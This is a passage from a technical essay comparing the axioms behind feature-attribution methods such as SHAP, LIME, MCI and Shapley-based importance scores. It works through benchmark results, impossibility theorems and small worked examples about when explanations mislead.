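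A separability failure can be correct behaviour. If two houses differ only in a column the model ignores, their explanations should be the same, because the null-player axiom gives that column a score of 0 for both. Honegger therefore assumes that the model has no superfluous features. Even then, trees split at thresholds, so two houses that differ by one square foot may take the same branch in every tree and should get the same scores. On the house-price data, the check also counts each pair twice, so the violations come from only 67 pairs for LIME and 14 for SHAP.

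For house prices, the stability test checks, for each house, whether more similar houses tend to have more similar explanations. A house passes if the rank correlation is above 0. The average correlation, 0.49 for LIME and 0.70 for SHAP, is more informative. For machine failures, Honegger instead grouped the explanations with a clustering algorithm and checked whether the groups matched the predicted outcomes. With the tree model, SHAP has more violations than LIME because most of the data are "no failure" cases and LIME's group for those matches slightly better, although SHAP's groups match better for all four kinds of failure. With the neural network, LIME's match for the third component is 0.94 under one clustering algorithm and 0.53 under another, so the result depends partly on the algorithm.

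A function that ignores the model can also pass these tests. If it returned each row's feature values as the scores, identical houses would get identical explanations, different houses would get different ones, and similar houses would get similar ones.

Honegger's counts are out of date because they describe software from 2018, and both libraries have changed since. Fixing the seed makes LIME's scores repeatable, although a different seed would still give different scores. In the 2026 comparison mentioned earlier, two seeds gave nearly the same ranking.

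### Models whose right answers are known

To get around the lack of correct scores, Carmichael and Scheirer explain models that are sums of separate parts. If the output is $g(x_1)+h(x_2,x_3)$, the contribution of $x_1$ and the joint contribution of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are known exactly. They add up each explainer's scores for features that share a part, then compare the results with these known contributions. They measure error as cosine distance, which is 0 when the scores have the right proportions. On three tabular datasets, with two kinds of model each, SHAP's error was between 0.000 and 0.003 and LIME's between 0.062 and 0.949.

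SHAP's axioms make this result almost inevitable. If SHAP fills in absent features from randomly chosen rows, additivity lets one explain $g$ and $h$ separately. The null-player axiom then restricts each part's credit to the features that part uses, and efficiency ensures that all of the credit is assigned. An exact calculation would therefore have no error, so the study mainly measures how closely the software approximates one. In 2,000 artificial models, the errors of all the methods, including SHAP, grew with the number of features and interactions.

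In the same study, Carmichael and Scheirer also found that a nearly correct sum is not reliable evidence that an explainer attributes the output to the right features. The rank correlation between the accuracy of the sum and the accuracy of the attributions was 1.00 for one model but only 0.20 for another.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network has one known behaviour, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, some features cancel others, as when a drug that lowers fever makes a normal temperature reading uninformative. In a third, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a number, as when salary matters more for older applicants. Other networks compute logical AND and OR. Most of the networks have ten inputs, and the researchers explained predictions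 for 1,000 rows in each of five trials. The table shows the mean squared difference from the expected scores for four of the seven methods.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interaction | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME (linear regression) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
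| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |

Every method in the table gets the weighted sum right. The other columns need careful reading because their expected scores can differ from exact Shapley values. Lee and colleagues derive these scores by switching features off in a particular order. Suppose a salary of 2 has a weight of 1 for younger applicants and 3 for older ones, and the applicant is older, so the output is 6. The expected scores are 6 for salary and 0 for age, because age is introduced first and has no effect while the salary is 0. Shapley's formula averages over this order and the one in which salary comes first, which gives 4 for salary and 2 for age. Both pairs add up to 6. Lee and colleagues introduce the yes-or-no feature first in this network, but last in the network with cancelling features.

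The cancelling features show that different explanations can all satisfy local efficiency. Suppose the temperature reading would lower the predicted risk by 2 and the drug cancels this effect. The expected scores are −2 for the temperature and 2 for the drug, exact Shapley values are −1 and 1, and Integrated Gradients gives 0 and 0 because this network's output does not change along the path the method follows. All three explanations add up to 0, as local efficiency requires. I find the last one the least helpful, since a doctor reading it would not learn that the drug affected the prediction.

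For logical AND, the expected scores match Shapley's formula, so the errors of the two Shapley methods come from estimation. Kernel SHAP's error is about 35 times that of Shapley value sampling. A likely reason is that Captum, the library that supplied both methods, by default evaluates only 25 of the 1,024 possible subsets of ten features for Kernel SHAP.

One of the networks amounts to a null-player test. Some of its features add the same amount to the score of every class, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so these features should get an importance of 0. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through a network, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a fault in Captum, a popular library, that users could easily have missed. Captum applied a normalising step to the probabilities, but DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended it for the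 raw class scores. Moving the step there reduced the error to 0.000.

### Proofs about formulas

Sarpong and Commey's survey of July 2026 uses theorems instead of experiments to check the main families of local methods against a list of axioms, with the results in one matrix. Besides completeness and symmetry, the list includes implementation invariance, which requires equal explanations for two models that compute the same function. Path-dependent TreeSHAP violates implementation invariance, as in the earlier example of two equivalent trees.

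The proof that Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness covers every dataset, which no benchmark can do. But the proof is about the formula, and a program can depart from the formula, as DeepLIFT's error in Captum shows. The survey's matrix is less current than its date suggests, because the literature search ended in April 2025 and covered little published after 2024.

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose four axioms about reliability. Explanations should change little when the input changes slightly, when a redundant feature is merged with its duplicate, when the model is retrained, and when the data distribution shifts. According to their analysis, LIME fails the axiom on small input changes because of its sampling, and Integrated Gradients meets that axiom only in part. SHAP fails the axioms on redundant features and distribution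 shift. They also prove that no axiom follows from the other three.

SHAP fails on redundant features because it satisfies efficiency and symmetry. Suppose two copies of a feature together account for 10 units of a prediction. Efficiency and symmetry give each copy 5. If an analyst removes one copy and the prediction stays the same, efficiency gives the remaining copy 10. Sengupta and colleagues compare the remaining copy's score before and after the removal, so SHAP fails because the score rises from 5 to 10. No method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and this version of their axiom together. The conflict would disappear if they compared the sum of both copies' scores before the removal with the remaining copy's score after it.

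The paper's measurements are weaker evidence than its definitions. It defines "drift" as the average distance between explanations before and after a change, which cannot be negative, but one of the drift values it reports for SHAP is −0.2885. The paper's own method scores exactly 0 throughout by construction. The paper also acknowledges that an explainer with constant output would get a perfect reliability score and be useless.

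### A cheaper rule that keeps two axioms

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, start from axioms and a limit on computing time, and look for a rule that meets both. Their rule uses only two pieces of information about each feature: what it adds to the empty set and what the full set loses without it. The average of the two is

$$b_j=\tfrac12\Big(v(\{j\})-v(\varnothing)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})\Big).$$

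These averages rarely add up to the right total, so the rule divides the remainder equally among the features with at least one nonzero value for the two quantities. The other features get 0. For 12 features, the rule needs 26 worths instead of 4,096.

The rule preserves the null-player property by restricting which columns share the remainder. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if three switches are on, and the table has a fourth column that the model ignores. Each switch has an average of ½, so the averages add up to 1.5 and the rule has to subtract ½ in total. If it subtracted equally from all four columns, the ignored column would get −1/8. Subtracting only from the three switches leaves each with 1/3 and the ignored column with 0, which are the exact Shapley values.

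Hiraki and colleagues prove that the rule equals exact SHAP whenever features interact only in pairs. They also prove that, for four or more features, it is the only rule that satisfies their five axioms, one of which limits how many worths a rule may use. They report that the rule agrees closely with exact SHAP in experiments on California house prices. To see how the methods scale, they added columns of random noise to the eight real features, up to 512 features in all.

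The smoke alarm shows that the shortcut can miss features that matter. Neither sensor does anything alone, and removing one changes nothing while the other remains. The shortcut therefore gives both sensors 0 and the power 1, where exact Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Its scores satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, even though the alarm would be silent without the sensors. Hiraki and colleagues accept that some features with a real influence will get 0 in order to reduce computation. Duplicated columns are common in real tables, so this problem could often be noticeable.

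### What quality metrics add

An axiom test returns a pass or a failure, and several of the explanations above pass despite being poor. Quality metrics measure the degree to which an explanation has a desirable property on real data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied five of these metrics to LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. They used logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on each of 32 classification datasets. From each dataset, they took up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five per class that all three misclassified.

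They left out Quantus's axiom metrics because these often suit only particular kinds of explanation. Three of the metrics they chose work as follows.

- Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's score and the change in output when one replaces that feature. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.
- Selectivity replaces the features one after another, starting with the highest score, and measures how much of the output remains. Lower is better.
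- Average sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the row changes slightly. Lower is better.

The researchers grouped the models by predictive performance. The table gives the range of the group averages for rows that all the models classified correctly.

| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
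| Selectivity | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation looks far more faithful than the other two methods, but like other removal rules, it is not guaranteed to satisfy efficiency. Pereira and colleagues note that its high faithfulness is partly circular, because the metric changes features in much the same way as the method does. The three methods score nearly the same on selectivity, which removes features cumulatively.

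Kernel SHAP is the least stable of the three under small changes to the row, a weakness that an efficiency check would not detect. The study used 200 samples per explanation, while a table with 20 features has more than a million feature sets, so sampling noise probably explains much of the instability. LIME's low sensitivity may not be a strength. It used a very narrow neighbourhood and a regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero, and scores that are always near zero cannot change much. Its low faithfulness fits this explanation. In a few groups, LIME's average change is larger than its reported maximum change, so the two must come from different random draws, and the sensitivity figures need some caution.

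The fourth metric is that maximum change. The fifth, complexity, measures how widely an explanation spreads credit across features, which the efficiency and symmetry axioms don't restrict. For misclassified rows in the best-performing group, average complexity was 5.22 for Kernel SHAP and 2.57 for feature ablation. The metric is an entropy, so these values correspond to equal credit for about 185 and 13 features. Both explanations could satisfy efficiency, but only the second is short enough for a loan officer to read. Complexity also correlated with the number of features in the dataset (0.71), and Pereira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depends more on data complexity than on how well the model predicts.

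## Are these the right demands to make?

Passing an axiom test matters only if the axiom suits the purpose, and researchers disagree about this most clearly when it comes to cloned columns. When an analyst adds a copy of an informative column, BP-FI lowers the original's score, because the total is fixed and the copies get equal scores.

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, argue that this is wrong for a scientist. Suppose a biologist suspects that a mechanism causes a disease, and therefore measures many proteins that the mechanism controls. Their levels rise and fall together, so the columns are near copies and split the Shapley credit between them. Each protein therefore looks less important as the biologist measures more of them, even if the biologist is right about the mechanism.

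They replace Shapley's axioms with three others:

- Marginal contribution: a feature scores at least as much as the full set loses without it.
- Elimination: removing columns from a table never raises the score of a column that remains.
- Minimalism: the scores are the smallest that satisfy the other two axioms.

Only one rule satisfies all three. Take any set $S$ and remove every column except feature $i$ and those in $S$. In this smaller table, the first axiom gives $i$ a score of at least $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, and by elimination its score in the full table is no lower. This is true for every $S$, so the score must be at least the largest such gain, and minimalism excludes anything higher:

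$$\mathrm{MCI}(i)=\max_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

For a two-column example, let a blood marker agree with a balanced yes-or-no diagnosis in three out of four patients, so that its dependency is ½. The second column is a clone of the marker. Either column alone is worth ½, and so are both together. BP-FI gives each

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-0\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac14,$$

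while MCI gives each the larger of the two gains, which is ½.

| Columns in the table | BP-FI, each | BP-FI, sum | MCI, each | MCI, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marker and one clone | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marker and nine clones | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

BP-FI suits someone who wants to know what share of the table's information each column accounts for. MCI suits someone looking for everything related to the disease, because a good marker keeps its score however many similar columns the laboratory adds. But MCI's scores sum to 5, which has no meaning on a scale where 1 is complete information, and they don't show that nine of the ten columns could be dropped.

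Copies of a feature can also change the ranking. In an example by Catav and colleagues, the target is 1 if $f_1$ is 1 and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is 1, where all three are coin flips. With mutual information as the worth, the Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After three copies of $f_1$ are added, the original and its copies score 0.15 each and the other two features score 0.18 each, so $f_1$ drops from first place to last. The MCI scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, with or without the copies.

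With Dep as the worth, MCI satisfies symmetry, range and bounds and violates only efficiency. It also never scores a feature below its own dependency, whereas BP-FI can. No method can meet both sets of demands in full, because they contradict each other on one point. Test 14 of the 468-method study requires that adding a column can lower another column's score, and the elimination axiom forbids this.

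MCI has practical drawbacks too. Like the Shapley value, it generally needs the worth of every subset. Computing only a sample of the gains can lower the result but never raise it. Errors in estimating the worths tend to raise it, because the formula picks the largest of many noisy gains. But MCI also identifies the set to which a feature adds the most, which may help a scientist decide where to look for an interaction.

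### Properties that cannot hold together

Some attractive properties conflict, so requiring all of them does not avoid these trade-offs. Harel and colleagues require the global worth of each feature set to be the average of its local worths, and each feature's global score to be the average of its local scores. They prove that no method can meet both requirements and also satisfy the MCI axioms. The proof assumes that the empty set has a global worth of 0 and that adding features never lowers the global worth.

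Suppose, for example, that either of two medical tests alone is enough to diagnose half of the patients, while the other half need both.

| | Worth of test 1 | Worth of test 2 | Worth of both | MCI of test 1 | Shapley value of test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom either test is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Patients who need both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Average of the local scores | | | | 1 | ½ |
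| Score from the average worths | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Test 1 has an MCI score of 1 for every patient but a global MCI score of ½, because the largest gain occurs in a different context for each group. Patients' Shapley values do average to the global value, because the Shapley value is a sum with fixed weights. An analyst therefore has to choose between scores that don't change when a feature is duplicated and scores that average to the global score.

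A second theorem by Harel and colleagues does affect Shapley values. It requires that whenever a model predicts the target perfectly, the scores for the model equal the scores for the data. Suppose a table records height in both centimetres and inches, and one perfect model uses only the centimetre column while another uses only the inch column. Each model gives the column it does not use a score of 0. Matching both models would give both columns 0 in the data scores, which by efficiency means the data contain no information, even though either column predicts the target perfectly. The argument needs a worth function that gives nothing to columns the model does not use. In the expected-output version of SHAP, two perfect models get the same scores because their outputs on the data are the same, so the contradiction does not arise.

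Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, found a conflict in explanations based on logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's output regardless of the other features' values, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all of these conditions has three abductive explanations: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

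The researchers wanted to turn such lists into importance scores using nothing but the explanations themselves. They prove that no rule can satisfy these four axioms:

- Minimal monotonicity: a feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it, and never falls when it gains one.
- Symmetry: renumbering the features does not affect their scores.
- Null feature: a feature in no explanation scores 0.
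- Efficiency: the scores add up to 1.

The proof uses two cases with four features. In the first, the only explanation is $\{1,2\}$, and the last three axioms give features 1 and 2 a score of ½ each. The second case adds the explanation $\{3,4\}$. Features 1 and 2 belong to the same explanation as before, so they keep their scores. By the same reasoning, features 3 and 4 also get ½ each, so the four scores sum to 2.

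Biradar and colleagues therefore give up the fixed total and propose three scores. The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain a feature. The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but divides the credit for each explanation among its features. The Responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature. The score in the last row of the next table keeps the fixed total instead. It applies Shapley's formula after assigning a worth of 1 to any set of features that guarantees approval and 0 to any other set.

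| | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Deegan-Packel | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Responsibility | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1 |

The Shapley row violates minimal monotonicity. If the bank dropped its rule about balances, the credit score's share would rise from 5/12 to 2/3, even though the credit score would still be an explanation by itself.

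The three logic-based indices did well on a model built to deceive SHAP. The model used race to classify realistic records of criminal defendants, but switched to harmless columns for the unrealistic rows that SHAP generates. SHAP ranked race first for 42% of the defendants, while the three indices did so for at least 86%. However, the comparison allowed ties, and the Responsibility index also ranked a harmless column first about 60% of the time. Finding all the abductive explanations is also intractable for most kinds of model.

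### When a correct sum says nothing about the slope

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the result with the widest consequences for local methods. It considers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method satisfies local efficiency. A linear method, which here means something specific, treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

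Suppose a model decides on loans using only the amount requested. An applicant who asks for 20,000 has an approval probability of 0.6, and the reference application, which asks for 50,000, has a probability of 0.2. Completeness then fixes the score for the amount at the difference, 0.4. But the probability might fall steadily as the amount increases, or it might rise until 22,000 and fall afterwards. The score is 0.4 in both cases, even though the applicant would improve their chances by asking for slightly less in the first and slightly more in the second.

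The theorem generalises this example. A user tries to tell from the scores alone which of two behaviours a model shows near a row, such as an output that rises with a feature or one that falls. For each behaviour, the user's rule has a worst-case rate of correct answers across the models that show it. For any complete and linear method, these two rates add up to at most 1, the total that a coin flip achieves.

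The proof assumes that the feature is continuous and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that can bend freely there, as neural networks can. The result doesn't apply to linear models, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. (Nor does it show that completeness and linearity conflict with each other, as Caraker and colleagues summarise it. Exact SHAP satisfies both.)

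A worst case over all models is a strict standard, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the curves $ax^n-x$ with a random $a$, and under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at $x=1$ between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and explained each network's predictions on 20 rows. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On simple tabular data, plain gradients and LIME could do better.

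They recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly. The loan applicant needs only the model's output for 19,000 and 21,000. None of this affects BP-FI, whose global scores describe data rather than slopes.

### Good axioms, wrong columns

Choosing columns for a model is one of the most common uses of importance scores. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that Shapley's axioms can work against this use. In one of their examples, three people share a taxi along a single route. The fare is 3 to the first home, 7 to the second and 10 to the third, and a group pays the fare for its longest ride. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. But if the passengers were features and the fare were the worth of a set of features, someone selecting features would need only the third, because the other two add nothing once it is present.

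In their second example, the ranking is more seriously misleading. Feature 1 is worth nothing alone, while features 2 and 3 are worth 7 each and also 7 together. Any set that contains feature 1 and at least one other feature is worth 10. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so an analyst who keeps the top two features ends up with a pair worth 7, when pairing feature 1 with either of the others would give 10. The MCI scores of 3, 10 and 10 lead to the same mistake.

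The problem also occurs with ordinary numerical data. Fryer and colleagues simulate a target that is the sum of three independent features plus noise, and add a fourth feature, $Z$, which is the same sum plus separate noise of equal size. $Z$ adds no information about the target once the other three are known. With $R^2$ as the worth, the exact Shapley values are 0.255 for $Z$ and 0.165 for each of the others. Selecting the three features with the highest values therefore keeps $Z$ and drops a real cause, which lowers $R^2$ from 0.75 to 0.625.

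They trace such failures to particular axioms. Symmetry gives two near copies of a feature the same high score, although selection needs only one of them. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the worth of the full feature set, although the purpose of selection is to find a smaller set. If adding features can lower the worth, the best subset may even be worth more than that total. This last objection does not apply to BP-FI, because Dep never falls when features are added.

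Local scores can credit a column that has no influence on the prediction. *Regional Explanations*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, shows this for models made of several linear pieces, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Suppose a model outputs $A$ when a switch is off and $B$ when it is on. The switch is on half the time, and $A$ and $B$ both average 0. Take a row where the switch is off, with $A=0$ and $B=8$. Changing $B$ in this row cannot affect the output. But in half of the Shapley orderings, $B$ is added before the switch and raises the expected output by 4, so $B$ scores 2 and the switch scores −2.

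The null-player axiom does not help here, because $B$ matters in other rows. One can defend the two scores as a record of how the switch cancels $B$, but they would mislead someone asking what affects this prediction. LIME has the same weakness on such models. The paper's alternative, R-LOCO, groups rows in which removing each feature has similar effects on predictive performance, and assigns each row its group's average removal scores.

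Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a still smaller example, a regression tree with two 0/1 features.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

The row to explain has both features equal to 1, so the output is 1. Only $x_1$ can change that, since the output stays at 1 for either value of $x_2$. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected output is ¾ with nothing known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 5/4 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both. The SHAP scores are therefore

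$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac54\right)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\,(1-1)=\tfrac14 .$$

The feature that guarantees the prediction scores 0, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

Létoffé and colleagues blame the worth function, not Shapley's formula. SHAP measures how far each feature moves the expected output, and two moves in opposite directions can cancel. Their corrected scores keep the formula but base the worth on logical explanations. In the simplest version, a set of features is worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, which gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Both SHAP and the corrected scores satisfy Shapley's axioms, so checking the axioms could not have revealed the problem with SHAP.

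### The case for axioms

Sarpong and Commey would reply that axioms are meant to expose such choices. Axioms can also be used to prove that two differently built methods are equivalent, which comparing charts of their scores could not do.

The dispute over clones supports this defence, because anyone who reads the efficiency and elimination axioms can predict and explain, before running either method, why BP-FI and MCI will disagree about duplicated columns. The defence is weaker for choices that the axioms leave open, above all the worth function. Taimeskhanov and Garreau add that the usual axioms for local scores tend to lead to similar methods. If so, these axioms are little help in choosing among those methods or finding a different kind.

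### A minimal axiom

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion propose requiring much less. Their minimal axiom is that a feature scores 0 if and only if it is independent of the target given all the other features. A feature therefore counts as important exactly when it holds some information about the target that the other features lack.

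By this standard, $Z$ in the simulation must score 0. In a similar example in the paper, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the target depends only on the first. With $R^2$ as the worth, the Shapley value of the second feature is $\tfrac12\times0.36=0.18$, although adding it to the first does not raise $R^2$.

The minimal axiom requires a score of 0 for a redundant column, but if that column is informative by itself, the bounds axiom requires a score of at least $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)/n$, which is above 0. No score can satisfy both axioms on such a table. BP-FI also violates the minimal axiom in the opposite direction. In the earlier clinic example, the type of test kit changes the probability of disease once the test result is known, so the minimal axiom requires a nonzero score, but BP-FI gives it 0.

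The main advantage of the minimal axiom is that an analyst can decide which scores differ from 0 by using existing tests of conditional independence that limit the rate of false discoveries. Keeping the ten highest-scoring columns does not limit that rate.

The axiom assumes that no column is an exact function of the others. Without this assumption, both copies of a duplicated column would score 0, however informative they were. The paper suggests removing repeated columns first or choosing one to represent each group. The bicycle table breaks the assumption in a less obvious way, because the number of days since data collection began determines both the season and the day of the week.

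The axiom also doesn't restrict the size of nonzero scores. A method that gave 7 to each column with unique information and 0 to the rest would satisfy it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues leave this open deliberately because they think further requirements depend on the purpose. For example, in a table of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. An analyst who wants to know what each column adds to the others should give both lower scores because of this overlap, but one who wants to know which columns predict prices well should not.

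### What giving up efficiency buys

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares rules from game theory, known as power indices, by the axioms each satisfies. It covers the Shapley value, the removal rule (which it calls the counterfactual index), the Banzhaf value and the Owen value. The Banzhaf value is the average of what a feature adds to each set of other features, with every set weighted equally. The Owen value uses Shapley's method to divide the total among groups chosen by the analyst, then divides each group's share among its members.

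| | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Agrees with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Owen | yes | no | yes | no |
| Banzhaf | no | yes | yes | no |
| Removal rule | no | yes | yes | yes |

The last column shows whether a score is positive, zero or negative exactly when removing the feature from the full set lowers the worth, leaves it unchanged or raises it. Only the removal rule guarantees this for every worth function, and it also gives the size of the change. On the small regression tree, it scores $x_1$ at $1-\tfrac54=-\tfrac14$ and $x_2$ at 0, so it identifies $x_1$ as the relevant feature, which SHAP fails to do.

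Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values have an advantage over the removal rule when adding features never lowers the worth, as with Dep. If the table holds some information, they always give at least one feature a nonzero score, whereas the removal rule can give every feature 0.

The binary table with a clone of $X_1$ shows how much the rules differ when they are applied to the same data with Dep as the worth. For the Owen value, $X_1$ and its clone form one group.

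| | Each copy of $X_1$ | $X_2$ and $X_3$, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (BP-FI) | 0.202 | 0.298 | 1 |
| Owen | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.161 | 0.268 | 0.857 |
| Removal rule | 0 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| MCI | 0.571 | 0.571 | 2.286 |

The Owen value solves a problem that BP-FI has with clones. The copies of $X_1$ together score exactly the 1/3 that $X_1$ had before, and the other bits keep their scores. But it can violate symmetry. If an analyst groups $X_1$ with $X_2$ in the original three-bit table, these score 0.321 each and $X_3$ scores 0.357, although all three are interchangeable. Grouping therefore makes sense only if the groups are meaningful. Naudot and colleagues give the example of fraud detection, where a foreign internet address, an unexpected location and the use of a private network are all signs of a suspicious login.

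Other indices measure how much one more feature adds on average, regardless of which feature it is. For the three bits these values are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and an analyst can use them to see how quickly extra columns stop being useful.

Naudot and colleagues advise analysts to decide how they will use the scores, choose the properties that use requires, and check whether another index would rank the features differently. They do not name a best index. On the table above, the copies of $X_1$ rank below the other bits under four of the rules but tie with them under MCI, so a biologist and an engineer could reasonably report different results from the same data.
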